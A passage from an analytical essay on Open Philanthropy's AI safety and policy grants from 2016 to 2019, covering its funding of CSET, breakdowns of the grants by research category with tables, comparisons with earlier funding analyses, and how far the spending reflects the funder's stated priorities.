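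This was a large effect for a new think tank, but it doesn't fit the original rationale well. Open Philanthropy had worried about Washington's preoccupation with technological superiority, and export controls are one way to preserve that superiority. The controls could still reduce risk by giving the leading developers more time to be careful, or increase it by making China less willing to cooperate. They are a good example of the uncertainty Muehlhauser described about whether an intervention helps or harms.

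#### The problem of a single funder

The strongest criticism of Open Philanthropy's policy grants is that they gave one private donor too much influence over the advice the American government received about AI. The grants to Danzig, the Wilson Center and CSET could have contributed to the appearance of expert consensus that worried Ahmed and her colleagues. A congressional aide might read *Technology Roulette*, attend a seminar and then ask CSET for a briefing, without realising that Open Philanthropy had funded all three.

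The connections were quite close. Open Philanthropy helped Danzig publish his report and cited it as a reason for funding CSET, and one of its former analysts joined CSET's founding team. But Danzig had drafted the report before he received any money, so Open Philanthropy was helping him spread an opinion he already held.

Open Philanthropy would reply that it was paying for nonpartisan analysis and did not require grantees to share its concerns about transformative AI. Officials also need technical advice, and without independent researchers they would depend more on companies with products to sell. Georgetown disclosed the source of the money from the start, and other experts can check what CSET publishes.

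This defends the research fairly well but is a weaker defence of how Open Philanthropy chose whom to fund. Matheny's values were part of the case for the grant, and Open Philanthropy had said it might withdraw its support if he left. The Hewlett grant reduced CSET's dependence only slightly, since it provided $1 million a year compared with Open Philanthropy's $11 million.

### CSET since then

CSET has continued beyond its original grant and the tenures of its first two leaders. Toner took over from Murdick on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. CSET still describes its job as analysing the security implications of new technologies for decision-makers.

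The field has become much more crowded. Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk in 2017, told Toner that technology and national security had gone from a topic funders would laugh at to one presidents post about. He thought CSET was doing sincere and useful work, but that such research now had far more money at stake and the debates around it had more bad faith. CSET was still taking part in those debates in August 2026, when its researcher Sam Bresnick published an article in *Barron's* on how the Trump administration's AI strategy could help China.

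## How the money divides, and how much depends on the sorting

Open Philanthropy's AI grants from 2016 to 2019 total $117.3 million. By activity, 51% of this went to strategy and 33% to empirical research. Most of the strategy money came from a single $55 million grant to Georgetown's policy centre, and most of the empirical research money from a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. Without those two grants, institution-building is the largest category and strategy the smallest.

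The table gives each award in full under the year Open Philanthropy dated it.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Theory |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | Theory |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | Theory |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | Empirical |
| 2017 | Stanford, Liang (planning) | $25,000 | Empirical |
| 2017 | Stanford, Liang | $1,337,600 | Empirical |
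| 2017 | Montreal, Bengio and colleagues | $2,400,000 | Empirical |
| 2017 | Berkeley, Levine and Dragan | $1,450,016 | Empirical |
| 2018 | Ought | $525,000 | Empirical |
| 2018 | Stanford, Boneh and Tramèr | $100,000 | Empirical |
| 2018 | Berkeley, Abbeel and Tamar | $1,145,000 | Empirical |
| 2019 | Ought | $1,000,000 | Empirical |
| 2019 | Berkeley, Steinhardt | $1,111,000 | Empirical |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (launch) | $5,555,550 | Institution-building |
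| 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $403,890 | Institution-building |
| 2018 | AI Fellowship | $1,245,000 | Institution-building |
| 2018 | Scholarships | $159,000 | Institution-building |
| 2018 | MIRI (retraining) | $150,000 | Institution-building |
| 2018 | GoalsRL workshop | $7,500 | Institution-building |
| 2019 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (engineers) | $250,000 | Institution-building |
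| 2019 | AI Fellowship | $2,325,000 | Institution-building |
| 2019 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $705,000 | Institution-building |
| 2019 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (supplement) | $200,000 | Institution-building |
| 2016 | George Mason, Hanson | $277,435 | Strategy |
| 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | Strategy |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | Strategy |
| 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | $1,995,425 | Strategy |
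| 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Strategy |
| 2017 | Yale, Dafoe | $299,320 | Strategy |
| 2018 | Oxford, Dafoe | $429,770 | Strategy |
| 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | Strategy |
| 2018 | Wilson Center | $400,000 | Strategy |
| 2019 | Georgetown, CSET | $55,000,000 | Strategy |

The table leaves out two very small awards, for the Distill prize and another workshop. Including them brings institution-building to 12 grants and the record to 35, but does not change any of the rounded figures below.

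| Category | Grants | Total | Share | Share without OpenAI and Georgetown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 3 | $6.9 million | 6% | 21% |
| Empirical | 10 | $39.1 million | 33% | 28% |
| Institution-building | 12 | $11.0 million | 9% | 34% |
| Strategy | 10 | $60.3 million | 51% | 16% |
| All | 35 | $117.3 million | 99% (rounding) | 99% of $32.3 million (rounding) |

Strategy has as many grants as empirical research, but excluding Georgetown they average only about $590,000. The three theory grants average $2.3 million, and all went to MIRI.

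### Moving the two large grants

OpenAI's staff mostly trained learning systems, but Open Philanthropy gave the money mainly for a role in the lab's decisions. Counting the grant as strategy raises strategy to 77% of the money and cuts empirical research to 8%. The Georgetown grant could reasonably count as institution-building, since it launched a new think tank. Moving only that grant raises institution-building to 56% and cuts strategy to 4%. If both grants count as institution-building, that category has 82%.

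Muehlhauser's guesses about how much of each grant supported AI governance, which Open Philanthropy published in 2020, are a partial check on this sorting. He put each grant in one of three bands: under 35%, 35% to 90%, or over 90%. Governance gets about $63 million if every grant is at the bottom of its band and about $86 million if every grant is at the top, or 54% to 73% of the money in the record. Even the low figure is above the 51% for strategy, because he thought at least a third of the OpenAI grant supported governance. The range is only a rough guide, because he chose the cutoffs for convenience and the guesses had no official role in budgeting.

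### Dividing the other $32 million

Different choices matter for the remaining 33 grants. Each row of the table changes one choice and leaves the others as they were. All shares exclude OpenAI and Georgetown.

| Change | Theory | Empirical | Institution-building | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 28% | 34% | 16% |
| Berkeley centre's launch grant counts as theory | 39% | 28% | 17% | 16% |
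| Berkeley centre's launch grant counts as empirical | 21% | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| AI Fellowship follows the fellows' research topics | 23% | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Liang, Levine–Dragan and Montreal grants count as institution-building | 21% | 12% | 50% | 16% |
| Half of MIRI's 2017 and 2019 money counts as empirical | 11% | 38% | 34% | 16% |
| Future of Humanity Institute's July 2018 award joins the record as strategy | 16% | 20% | 25% | 39% |
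| MIRI's February 2020 award joins the record | 37% | 23% | 28% | 13% |

Any of the four categories can come first, depending on how the grants are sorted. Much of this variation comes from the grant that launched Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which paid for both theorems and experiments and makes up 17% of the $32 million that remains without OpenAI and Georgetown. Counting it as theory raises theory's share of the full $117.3 million from 6% to 11%. Counting CHAI's four smaller grants as theory too raises the share to 12%, or 43% without OpenAI and Georgetown. These higher figures overstate theory's share, because CHAI's researchers also ran experiments.

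In their row, the Liang, Levine–Dragan and Montreal grants are sorted by purpose, which was largely to reach younger researchers. Sorted this way, half of the $32 million went to institution-building, though the students that money supported spent their time on experiments.

Strategy is the largest category only if the count includes the Future of Humanity Institute's 2018 award, which is outside the AI record. Open Philanthropy gives the committed sum as $12,250,810, while Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $12,066,809. The gap probably comes from updates, since Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant page records changes in November 2018, June 2019 and September 2019. The gap doesn't affect the rounded shares, but how much of the award is counted as AI does. Adding only the part that Muehlhauser guessed was for AI governance puts strategy at 26% at most, behind institution-building at 30%.

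### Counting money by year

The totals so far treat a five-year promise and a one-year promise as the same kind of thing. The Berkeley centre's $5,555,550 looks much bigger than the $3,750,000 that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in 2017. But the first was for five years and the second for three:

- Berkeley: $5,555,550 / 5 = $1,111,110 a year.
- MIRI: $3,750,000 / 3 = $1,250,000 a year.

In 2018, when both grants were running, MIRI was therefore receiving slightly more. The full awards are the better measure of how much Open Philanthropy was willing to commit, and the yearly rates are the better measure of how much work it was paying for at a given time.

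The same adjustment matters even more for the two large grants. Georgetown's award is almost twice as big as OpenAI's, but the yearly rates are close, at $11 million and $10 million, and OpenAI's grant began almost two years earlier. If each award is spread evenly from its start, OpenAI had received about $28 million by the end of 2019 and Georgetown only $11 million. All strategy grantees together could have received at most $16.3 million by then. Empirical research therefore received the most money during the period, even though strategy was promised more.

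The December 2019 cutoff also lowers theory's share of the money. Including the $7,703,750 that MIRI received in February 2020 would more than double MIRI's total, to $14.6 million, and raise theory's share to about 12%. (Without Ben Delo's part of that award, MIRI's total would still rise by 90%.) The 12% is somewhat too high, because it leaves out other grantees' awards from early 2020.

### Results that hold under every choice

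OpenAI and Georgetown account for most of the money in every version that includes them. Their share is 72% in the basic count and about 66% if the 2018 Future of Humanity Institute award is added in full. It is at least 54% if only money paid out before 2020 is counted.

Theory's share also stays small under each of these changes, ranging from 3%, if half of MIRI's later money paid for other work, to 12%. Empirical research still gets more than theory even if OpenAI is counted as strategy, with $9.1 million against $6.9 million. Theory would get more only if two changes were made at once, such as removing OpenAI and counting the Berkeley centre as theory.

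Strategy's lead is much less secure. It disappears if Georgetown counts as an institution or if the money is counted year by year. The order of the four categories within the remaining $32 million is too unstable to rely on.

### Earlier attempts to sort the money

Earlier analyses of AI safety funding used slightly different categories. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017), written for the Centre for Effective Altruism and republished by AI Impacts, estimated the whole field's budgets from 2014 to 2017. Farquhar tried to count money when people did the work rather than when a funder announced a grant. For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the share of their budgets that went to it.

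By this method, the field spent about $6.6 million in 2016. Roughly 71% went to technical safety, 23% to strategy, and most of the rest to ethics and outreach. MIRI's budget of $1.75 million was 27% of the total, so theory made up a much larger share of the field's spending than it later did of Open Philanthropy's grants.

Open Philanthropy's AI awards dated 2016 also happen to total about $6.6 million, but the two figures measure different things. Most of Open Philanthropy's total is the five-year grant to the Berkeley centre. Farquhar counted only about $50,000 of spending there in 2016 and expected $500,000 in 2017, because a new centre needs time to hire.

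Farquhar thought OpenAI had at most the equivalent of one and a half full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, and he assumed each cost about $300,000 a year. That comes to $450,000 a year, or $1.35 million over the three years of the OpenAI grant. Counting that amount instead of the full $30 million would cut the empirical total from $39.1 million to $10.4 million. The $1.35 million estimate is probably too low, since the team could grow, and Farquhar called his industry figures very rough.

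Farquhar also warned that budgets are an imperfect measure of effort. In his model, a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much without doing ten times as much good. University research was cheaper per person. Liang's main grant, about $334,000 a year, was only slightly more than Farquhar's figure for one industry researcher but was meant to support several people.

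Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, looked for trends in 107 grants labelled AI, adjusted for inflation, but did not sort them by type of research. The average grant size showed almost no trend. The yearly total rose by about $9 million a year from 2015 to 2021, but with only seven yearly totals, chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 11% of the time.

The trend from 2016 to 2019 is hard to see because the yearly totals depend heavily on a few large awards. Awards totaled $6.6 million in 2016, $43.2 million in 2017, $4.3 million in 2018 and $63.2 million in 2019. OpenAI accounts for 69% of the 2017 total and Georgetown for 87% of the 2019 total. Grilo found that grant sizes were consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. The median grant from 2016 to 2019 was $500,000, while the mean was about $3.4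 million.

The closest precedent is *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024. Its author downloaded the grants with the AI label, excluded policy grants and sorted the rest into clusters that included "Empirical", "Theory" and "Fieldbuilding". The analysis found $28 million of technical grants in 2024 by then, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Technical funding outside evaluations had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

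The author sorted most grants by title alone and expected some errors. This works reasonably well for a title like "Research on AI Benchmarks", but it would work badly for 2016 to 2019, when nine grants with 35% of the money were for general support. A title that contains only "OpenAI" and "General Support" doesn't indicate the type of research.

Setting policy aside in the same way leaves $57.0 million from 2016 to 2019, of which 69% went to empirical research, 19% to institution-building and 12% to theory. The empirical share is close to the 68% for evaluations in 2024, but about three-quarters of the empirical money went to OpenAI. Without OpenAI, the share falls to 34%. None of the earlier grants was mainly for benchmarks. The categories also differ. Benchmarks would count as empirical research here because they measure learning systems, but the 2024 analysis grouped them with forecasting.

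### Grants in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had made more than 320 grants under the AI label, worth over $450 million. The grants of 2016 to 2019 make up about a ninth of those grants and a quarter of the money. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of Coefficient Giving's page for the renamed fund, "Navigating Transformative AI", gives a total of more than 480 grants.

Funding for technical work has grown a great deal in absolute terms. The 2025 call for technical safety proposals was for $40 million, according to Longterm Wiki, slightly more than all the empirical grants from 2016 to 2019, including OpenAI's. Funding for strategy has grown too. One page of the database, covering mostly grants from around early 2025, lists 23 AI-labelled grants with stated amounts, totalling $27.0 million. When these are sorted mainly by title, strategy accounts for about 77% of the money. The largest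 awards went to an AI governance programme at Oxford ($5.4 million), the forecasting group Epoch AI ($4.1 million), research at MIT on trends in AI and their effects ($3.6 million) and the Centre for the Governance of AI ($3.0 million).

These figures cover only a short period of grantmaking, and a batch of awards from the technical call could change the split completely. They do suggest that strategy funding no longer depends on a single grant. The largest of these awards is a fifth of the $27.0 million, while Georgetown's grant made up 91% of the strategy money from 2016 to 2019.

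Theory also has new recipients. The same Open Philanthropy list includes a grant with no stated amount to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. It also includes $1,557,000 for Timaeus, a research group that works on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to explain how neural networks learn. If the Timaeus grant counts as theory, theory's share of the $27.0 million is about 6%, the same as in 2016 to 2019. But Timaeus also tests its ideas on trained networks, which makes its grant empirical under the main rule and leaves the Texas grant as the only clear example of theory on the list.

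Coefficient Giving's own categories do not separate theory from experiments. In 2026 its AI fund had separate leads for technical safety, governance and capacity building. Under those categories, 39% of the grant money from 2016 to 2019 went to technical safety, 51% to governance and 9% to capacity building. The technical category includes both MIRI's mathematics and Berkeley's work with robots.

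## What the funder said it wanted, and what the grants show of it

In its published plans for AI, Open Philanthropy wrote mostly about how many people were working on the risks, how capable they were and where they could work. It never said what share of its funding should go to theory or to experiments. Its aims changed little between 2016 and 2019, but it did not foresee in these plans either of the two grants that dominate the record.

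### The plan of May 2016

Karnofsky set out the first full plan in a blog post in May 2016. Only a few organisations focused on AI risk, most of them with ties to effective altruism, and he saw little overlap between their staff and experienced machine learning researchers. He wanted top AI researchers to play a leading part, and more institutions with policy expertise to consider how governments and companies should act in different scenarios.

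Much of his near-term goal was therefore to get more people thinking about the risks, especially people with strong technical backgrounds. He thought this could pay off even if their first research turned out to be useless, though it would work best if the research was plausibly useful. He planned to look for four main kinds of grant:

- "Shovel-ready" grants to existing groups, meaning grants that staff could investigate quickly.
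- Money for the most important technical problems, through academic centres, calls for proposals, workshops or individual researchers.
- Independent analysis of strategy and policy.
- Fellowships and similar programmes, to produce more people who understood both machine learning and its risks.

Most of the technical problems he listed were about learning systems, such as how to teach them human values or get them to detect changes in their circumstances. One of the six items was a better theoretical understanding of how powerful AI systems should behave.

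Karnofsky was limited by staff time rather than money. He called AI a bigger bet that year than any other focus area, but he meant in senior staff time. He wasn't sure that large grants would follow, and he knew of few that were ready to make. Staff had asked 35 AI researchers to talk and had spoken with 25. They found fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk.

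Karnofsky's change of mind helps explain the emphasis on people. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016, he says he once took the lack of expert support for MIRI as a sign that experts had good counterarguments. By early 2015 he had decided that no such experts existed, because no established field covered the risks of advanced AI. Nobody that he knew of had clearly thought harder about those risks than Nick Bostrom or MIRI's staff. A funder who believes this has a reason to support Bostrom and MIRI immediately, whatever it thinks of their papers, and then to help create the missing field.

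### Field-building in 2017

Dewey (2017) called field-building the "basic plan" in a talk to an effective altruism audience. He thought a good outcome was much more likely if professionals had been working on AI's risks and criticising each other for years before transformative AI arrived than if it arrived early and by surprise, when few people had spent their careers on those risks. Field-building also gave Open Philanthropy something to measure, because a funder can track how a field grows but can't run the arrival of transformative AI several times to learn which grants help.

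Dewey was much clearer about how to build the field of technical research than that of strategy. University departments already had people with the skills for alignment research, so funding professors, students and workshops could have a direct effect. Strategy research didn't fit naturally into any academic department, and it needed people who understood geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning together. Dewey said Open Philanthropy wasn't really sure how to build that field, and called its work there "scattered and experimental".

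A major test for any grant was whether the work would be useful if artificial general intelligence arrived within about 20 years. Dewey put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, and thought Open Philanthropy could make the most difference in that case. He argued that building an academic field, though slow, could pass the test because doctoral students already had many of the necessary skills. For example, a student who started in 2018 and finished in 2023 would have 13 years to work before 2036.

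Karnofsky described the same goal at an event in June 2017 (transcript in GiveWell 2017). He said Open Philanthropy could count the people working on safety, ask its technical advisors how good they and their research were, and try to increase both the number and the quality. Senior researchers rarely change subject, he said, and junior ones avoid a subject that no senior people work on, so Open Philanthropy would fund both groups and expect each to help the other. He admitted that this would make it hard to tell which grants had worked.

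Another problem was that many of the best jobs and much of the prestige were in industry. Open Philanthropy knew how to fund academics and could make a grant to OpenAI, but it could not make one to Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs. Karnofsky also said that much of the value of doing safety research at the time came from building a community. He called the value of ten years of pure safety research, done before AI became more capable, "quite questionable".

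In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Karnofsky still wanted a larger field around AI alignment. He also drew a warning from Open Philanthropy's research on earlier attempts to build fields. Promoters of nanotechnology and, he believed, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) had attracted publicity without building strong ties to scientists, which made some topics almost impossible to work on in universities. His warning gives another reason for the grants to well-regarded professors at Berkeley, Stanford and Montreal.

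### Which grants followed

The table compares the plan of May 2016 with the main grants up to the end of 2019.

| Planned in May 2016 | Main grants | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel-ready grants to existing groups | MIRI, $500,000; Future of Humanity Institute, $2.0 million | August 2016 and March 2017 |
| Work on technical problems | Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, $5.6 million; university labs, $7.6 million | From August 2016 |
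| Strategy and policy analysis | Small grants, $3.3 million without the Future of Humanity Institute; Georgetown, $55 million | Small grants from 2016, Georgetown in January 2019 |
| Fellowships and similar programmes | AI Fellowship, $3.6 million | First class in May 2018 |
| Not in the plan | OpenAI, $30 million | March 2017 |

The grants match the plan for technical research most closely. Within three months Open Philanthropy was funding an academic centre, and within about a year it was supporting several professors. But it made little use of calls for proposals. It seems to have supported only one in these years, with $100,000 through the Future of Life Institute. Longterm Wiki dates that grant to May 2017, and it falls outside the AI record. Open Philanthropy preferred to find professors through conversation, which took up the staff time that Karnofsky had called scarce.

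The fellowship came two years after Dewey proposed it. He had hoped to offer it in autumn 2017, and Open Philanthropy had published a description by early November, so much of the remaining delay was probably spent taking applications and choosing students.

Strategy grants came even more slowly, as Dewey's remarks would suggest. The large grant that eventually came was close to something Karnofsky had described in 2016. He had worried that people paid to discuss the misuse of AI would want attention and might provoke premature regulation. But he was interested in institutions that could give credible public advice on whether governments should regulate, even if the advice was to do nothing for the foreseeable future. Nothing in the plan indicated that one such institution would receive almost half the money.

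In the 2016 post, Karnofsky mentioned OpenAI only to show what other funders were doing, noting that Elon Musk was putting time and money into it. His list of planned grants ended with any other good opportunities that came up, the only item that could cover buying a role in an AI company.

#### The yearly forecasts

Karnofsky also compared plans with results each year. He had said that AI grants in 2016 might not be large and that the main aim was to prepare for later ones. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, he reported that the year's AI grants came to about $11 million and emphasized new places for safety research in universities and projects that were ready to start once funded. His total is higher than the $6.6 million dated 2016 in the record because he included the Montreal and Future of Humanity Institute grants, which Open Philanthropy later dated 2017.

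Karnofsky guessed that the 2017 total for AI would be broadly similar. *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reports a total of about $40 million, including $30 million for OpenAI. His guess was good if OpenAI is excluded, which leaves roughly $10 million.

Karnofsky gave no figure for AI in his plan for 2018, but he wrote that work on the long-term future was generally less ready for funding than work on present problems, and that Open Philanthropy might set money aside for it. The Georgetown grant, which he counted under 2018, made up 93% of that year's $59.3 million.

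In the review of 2018, Karnofsky again chose to hold money in reserve and avoid major growth in total giving. The AI grants dated 2019 totaled $8.2 million excluding Georgetown, which is consistent with that choice. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, he highlighted the renewals for MIRI and Ought and the second class of fellows.

Another of Open Philanthropy's 2019 plans was to examine some of the debatable beliefs behind its choice of causes, including the belief that transformative AI had a reasonable chance of arriving by 2036. This proved harder than expected, and three reports on the subject were still unfinished by the next annual review. Karnofsky had published his reasons for the belief about AI in 2016, but Open Philanthropy committed all $117 million before finishing this more thorough check.

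### From spending to priorities

Open Philanthropy gave almost six times as much to empirical research as to theory, or only about a third more if OpenAI is left out. A funder presumably gives more to work it values more, but the size of a grant also depends on much besides preference.

The most obvious complication is that some kinds of research cost more than others. Suppose a funder wants ten people working on theory and ten on experiments. The theorists cost $150,000 each, for a total of $1.5 million. The experimenters cost $300,000 each and share $1 million of computing, for a total of $4 million. Experiments then get 73% of the money, even though the funder has no preference between the two. This could explain part of the gap between OpenAI and MIRI, but it explains less about the university labs, where students are fairly cheap.

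Grantees also differ in how much money they can use. The Georgetown team could use $11 million a year from the start. Open Philanthropy set the Montreal grant by asking the professors what they could spend productively on safety, and did something similar for MIRI. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020. The theory total for those years therefore depended heavily on how fast one organisation expected to grow.

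MIRI received half of its estimate because Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, which would leave the organisation "fragile". The grant was also conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Under this rule, equally promising groups could receive different amounts. If two such groups could each use $4 million a year, and other donors gave one $2 million and the other $500,000, Open Philanthropy could match those amounts but not exceed them, so it could give the first group up to four times as much. Georgetown's centre was clearly an exception, since Open Philanthropy provided most of its known early funding.

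Other donors can also make a grant unnecessary. Open Philanthropy gave its staff questions to consider about a grant, including what need it would meet among all the organisations working on a cause and how else someone might meet that need. A funder that thinks this way may spend nothing on work it considers vital. For example, Dewey was very encouraged when safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind began publishing together, but Google was already paying for DeepMind's share of the work.

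A grant also does not show that Open Philanthropy believed in the research, because it made some grants partly for other reasons. It supported MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's agenda, and it funded Bengio's work in Montreal although some of its advisors had doubts about his plans.

Money may be the wrong measure of the funder's priorities, since staff time was scarcer. Dewey alone spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research before the $500,000 grant, or one hour for every $5,000. At that rate, he would have needed 6,000 hours for the OpenAI grant, which is about three years of full-time work. Measured by staff time, theory was a much higher priority than its 6% share of the money suggests. But much of that time went into finding out whether the research was any good, so it doesn't show that the funder approved of it.

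Staff could also fund only people they knew about. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that programme officers should depend heavily on their networks, because people share the most useful information, such as who is good at their job, only with those they trust. He worried that almost everyone advising a funder hopes for money from it and so avoids criticising it. If a type of research received few grants, staff could therefore have disliked it, or just not have met anyone who did it.

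Changes in support for a single grantee avoid some of these problems, especially when the funder explains the change. The clearest case is the large increase in MIRI's funding in 2017. MIRI's costs and its other donors still affected the amount, but the main reason Open Philanthropy gave was the favourable review of logical induction, which is direct evidence that its opinion of the research had improved.

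### Did early funding favour theory about ideal agents?

Because MIRI was prominent in the early years of AI safety, early funders might seem to have paid mostly for mathematics about idealised agents. The best evidence for this comes from outside Open Philanthropy: Farquhar's estimate that MIRI's budget was 27% of all AI safety spending in 2016. MIRI was also one of the first groups Open Philanthropy funded under its AI programme, and it received more in these years than any of the university labs.

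But even 27% is a minority of the field's spending, and theory received only 3% to 12% of Open Philanthropy's money, depending on how the grants are sorted. Open Philanthropy also kept its first award to MIRI small because of its doubts about theory, and Karnofsky's 2016 list of technical problems was mostly about learning systems. The claim is wrong about Open Philanthropy, though it may be true of the years before 2015, when few other groups specialised in AI risk.

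### Did Open Philanthropy choose machine learning over theory?

This is more plausible, and the strongest evidence for it comes from what the advisors and Dewey said, rather than from the money. Open Philanthropy's advisors thought MIRI's research was least likely to help if transformative AI came soon through deep learning, and Dewey's 20-year test also concerned AI that came soon. If staff accepted both views, they had a clear reason to prefer work on learning systems. Dewey's research priorities, reward learning and reliability, suggest that they did.

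The grants to MIRI don't fit a choice of one type of research over the other. Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million, about the most it would normally give any organisation, and it renewed its support in 2019 and 2020. The committee that set the 2019 and 2020 amounts wasn't judging theory in particular, but a funder that had decided against theory could easily have stopped then.

The empirical total is also poor evidence that Open Philanthropy chose empirical research over theory, because about three-quarters of the money went to OpenAI, mainly for a partnership. Outside OpenAI, the two categories differ by $2.2 million, and reclassifying one or two grants could remove that difference. Open Philanthropy probably did think that a typical machine learning project was a better bet than a typical piece of MIRI's theory, but it had more money than good opportunities, so it could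 fund both.

### Was it buying people and relationships?

On this reading, Open Philanthropy looked for capable people and useful positions, and the type of research it funded depended mostly on what those people happened to do. This fits what Karnofsky and Dewey said throughout, and it fits the terms of the grants, which let Bengio replace all his projects and let the fellows change topic. Open Philanthropy explained its grants for OpenAI, Georgetown, the launch of the Berkeley centre and the fellowship mainly by pointing to a partnership, a leader, a new institution or promising students. Those grants account for about 80% of the money.

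The terms for ending a grant are a stricter test of what the funder said it wanted. Support for Georgetown's centre depended on Jason Matheny staying, and support for Liang depended mainly on whether alignment research suited him and his students. The Montreal grant was the only one whose renewal depended mostly on the directions the research took.

MIRI's 2017 grant is the best evidence against reading the grants as mainly support for talent, because it was a large increase made partly because of a judgement about a particular theorem. The staff also had opinions about which problems mattered, and wanted to know professors personally partly so that they could steer them towards those problems. But the reading is hard to disprove, since almost every research grant pays people. A funder that couldn't judge the research would also have good reason to describe its grants as support for talent.

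Still, this is the most convincing of the three, as long as it doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy was indifferent to the research. The quality and subject of the work helped determine who was worth funding, but had much less influence on how much each recipient got, except in MIRI's case.

### One funder and the whole field

These grants were only part of the spending on AI safety. In 2018 MIRI spent $3.5 million, but its grant from Open Philanthropy provided only $1.25 million a year, so almost two-thirds of that spending doesn't appear in Open Philanthropy's record. The record also leaves out Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, most of the cost of safety research inside companies, and government and university money for related work.

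Scaling up Open Philanthropy's grants as if it were a typical funder would not correct for this. It looked for gaps in funding, so it had a reason to spend less where others spent more. If another donor had paid for all of MIRI's work in 2017, theory would have almost disappeared from Open Philanthropy's grants, even though MIRI's research would have continued unchanged.
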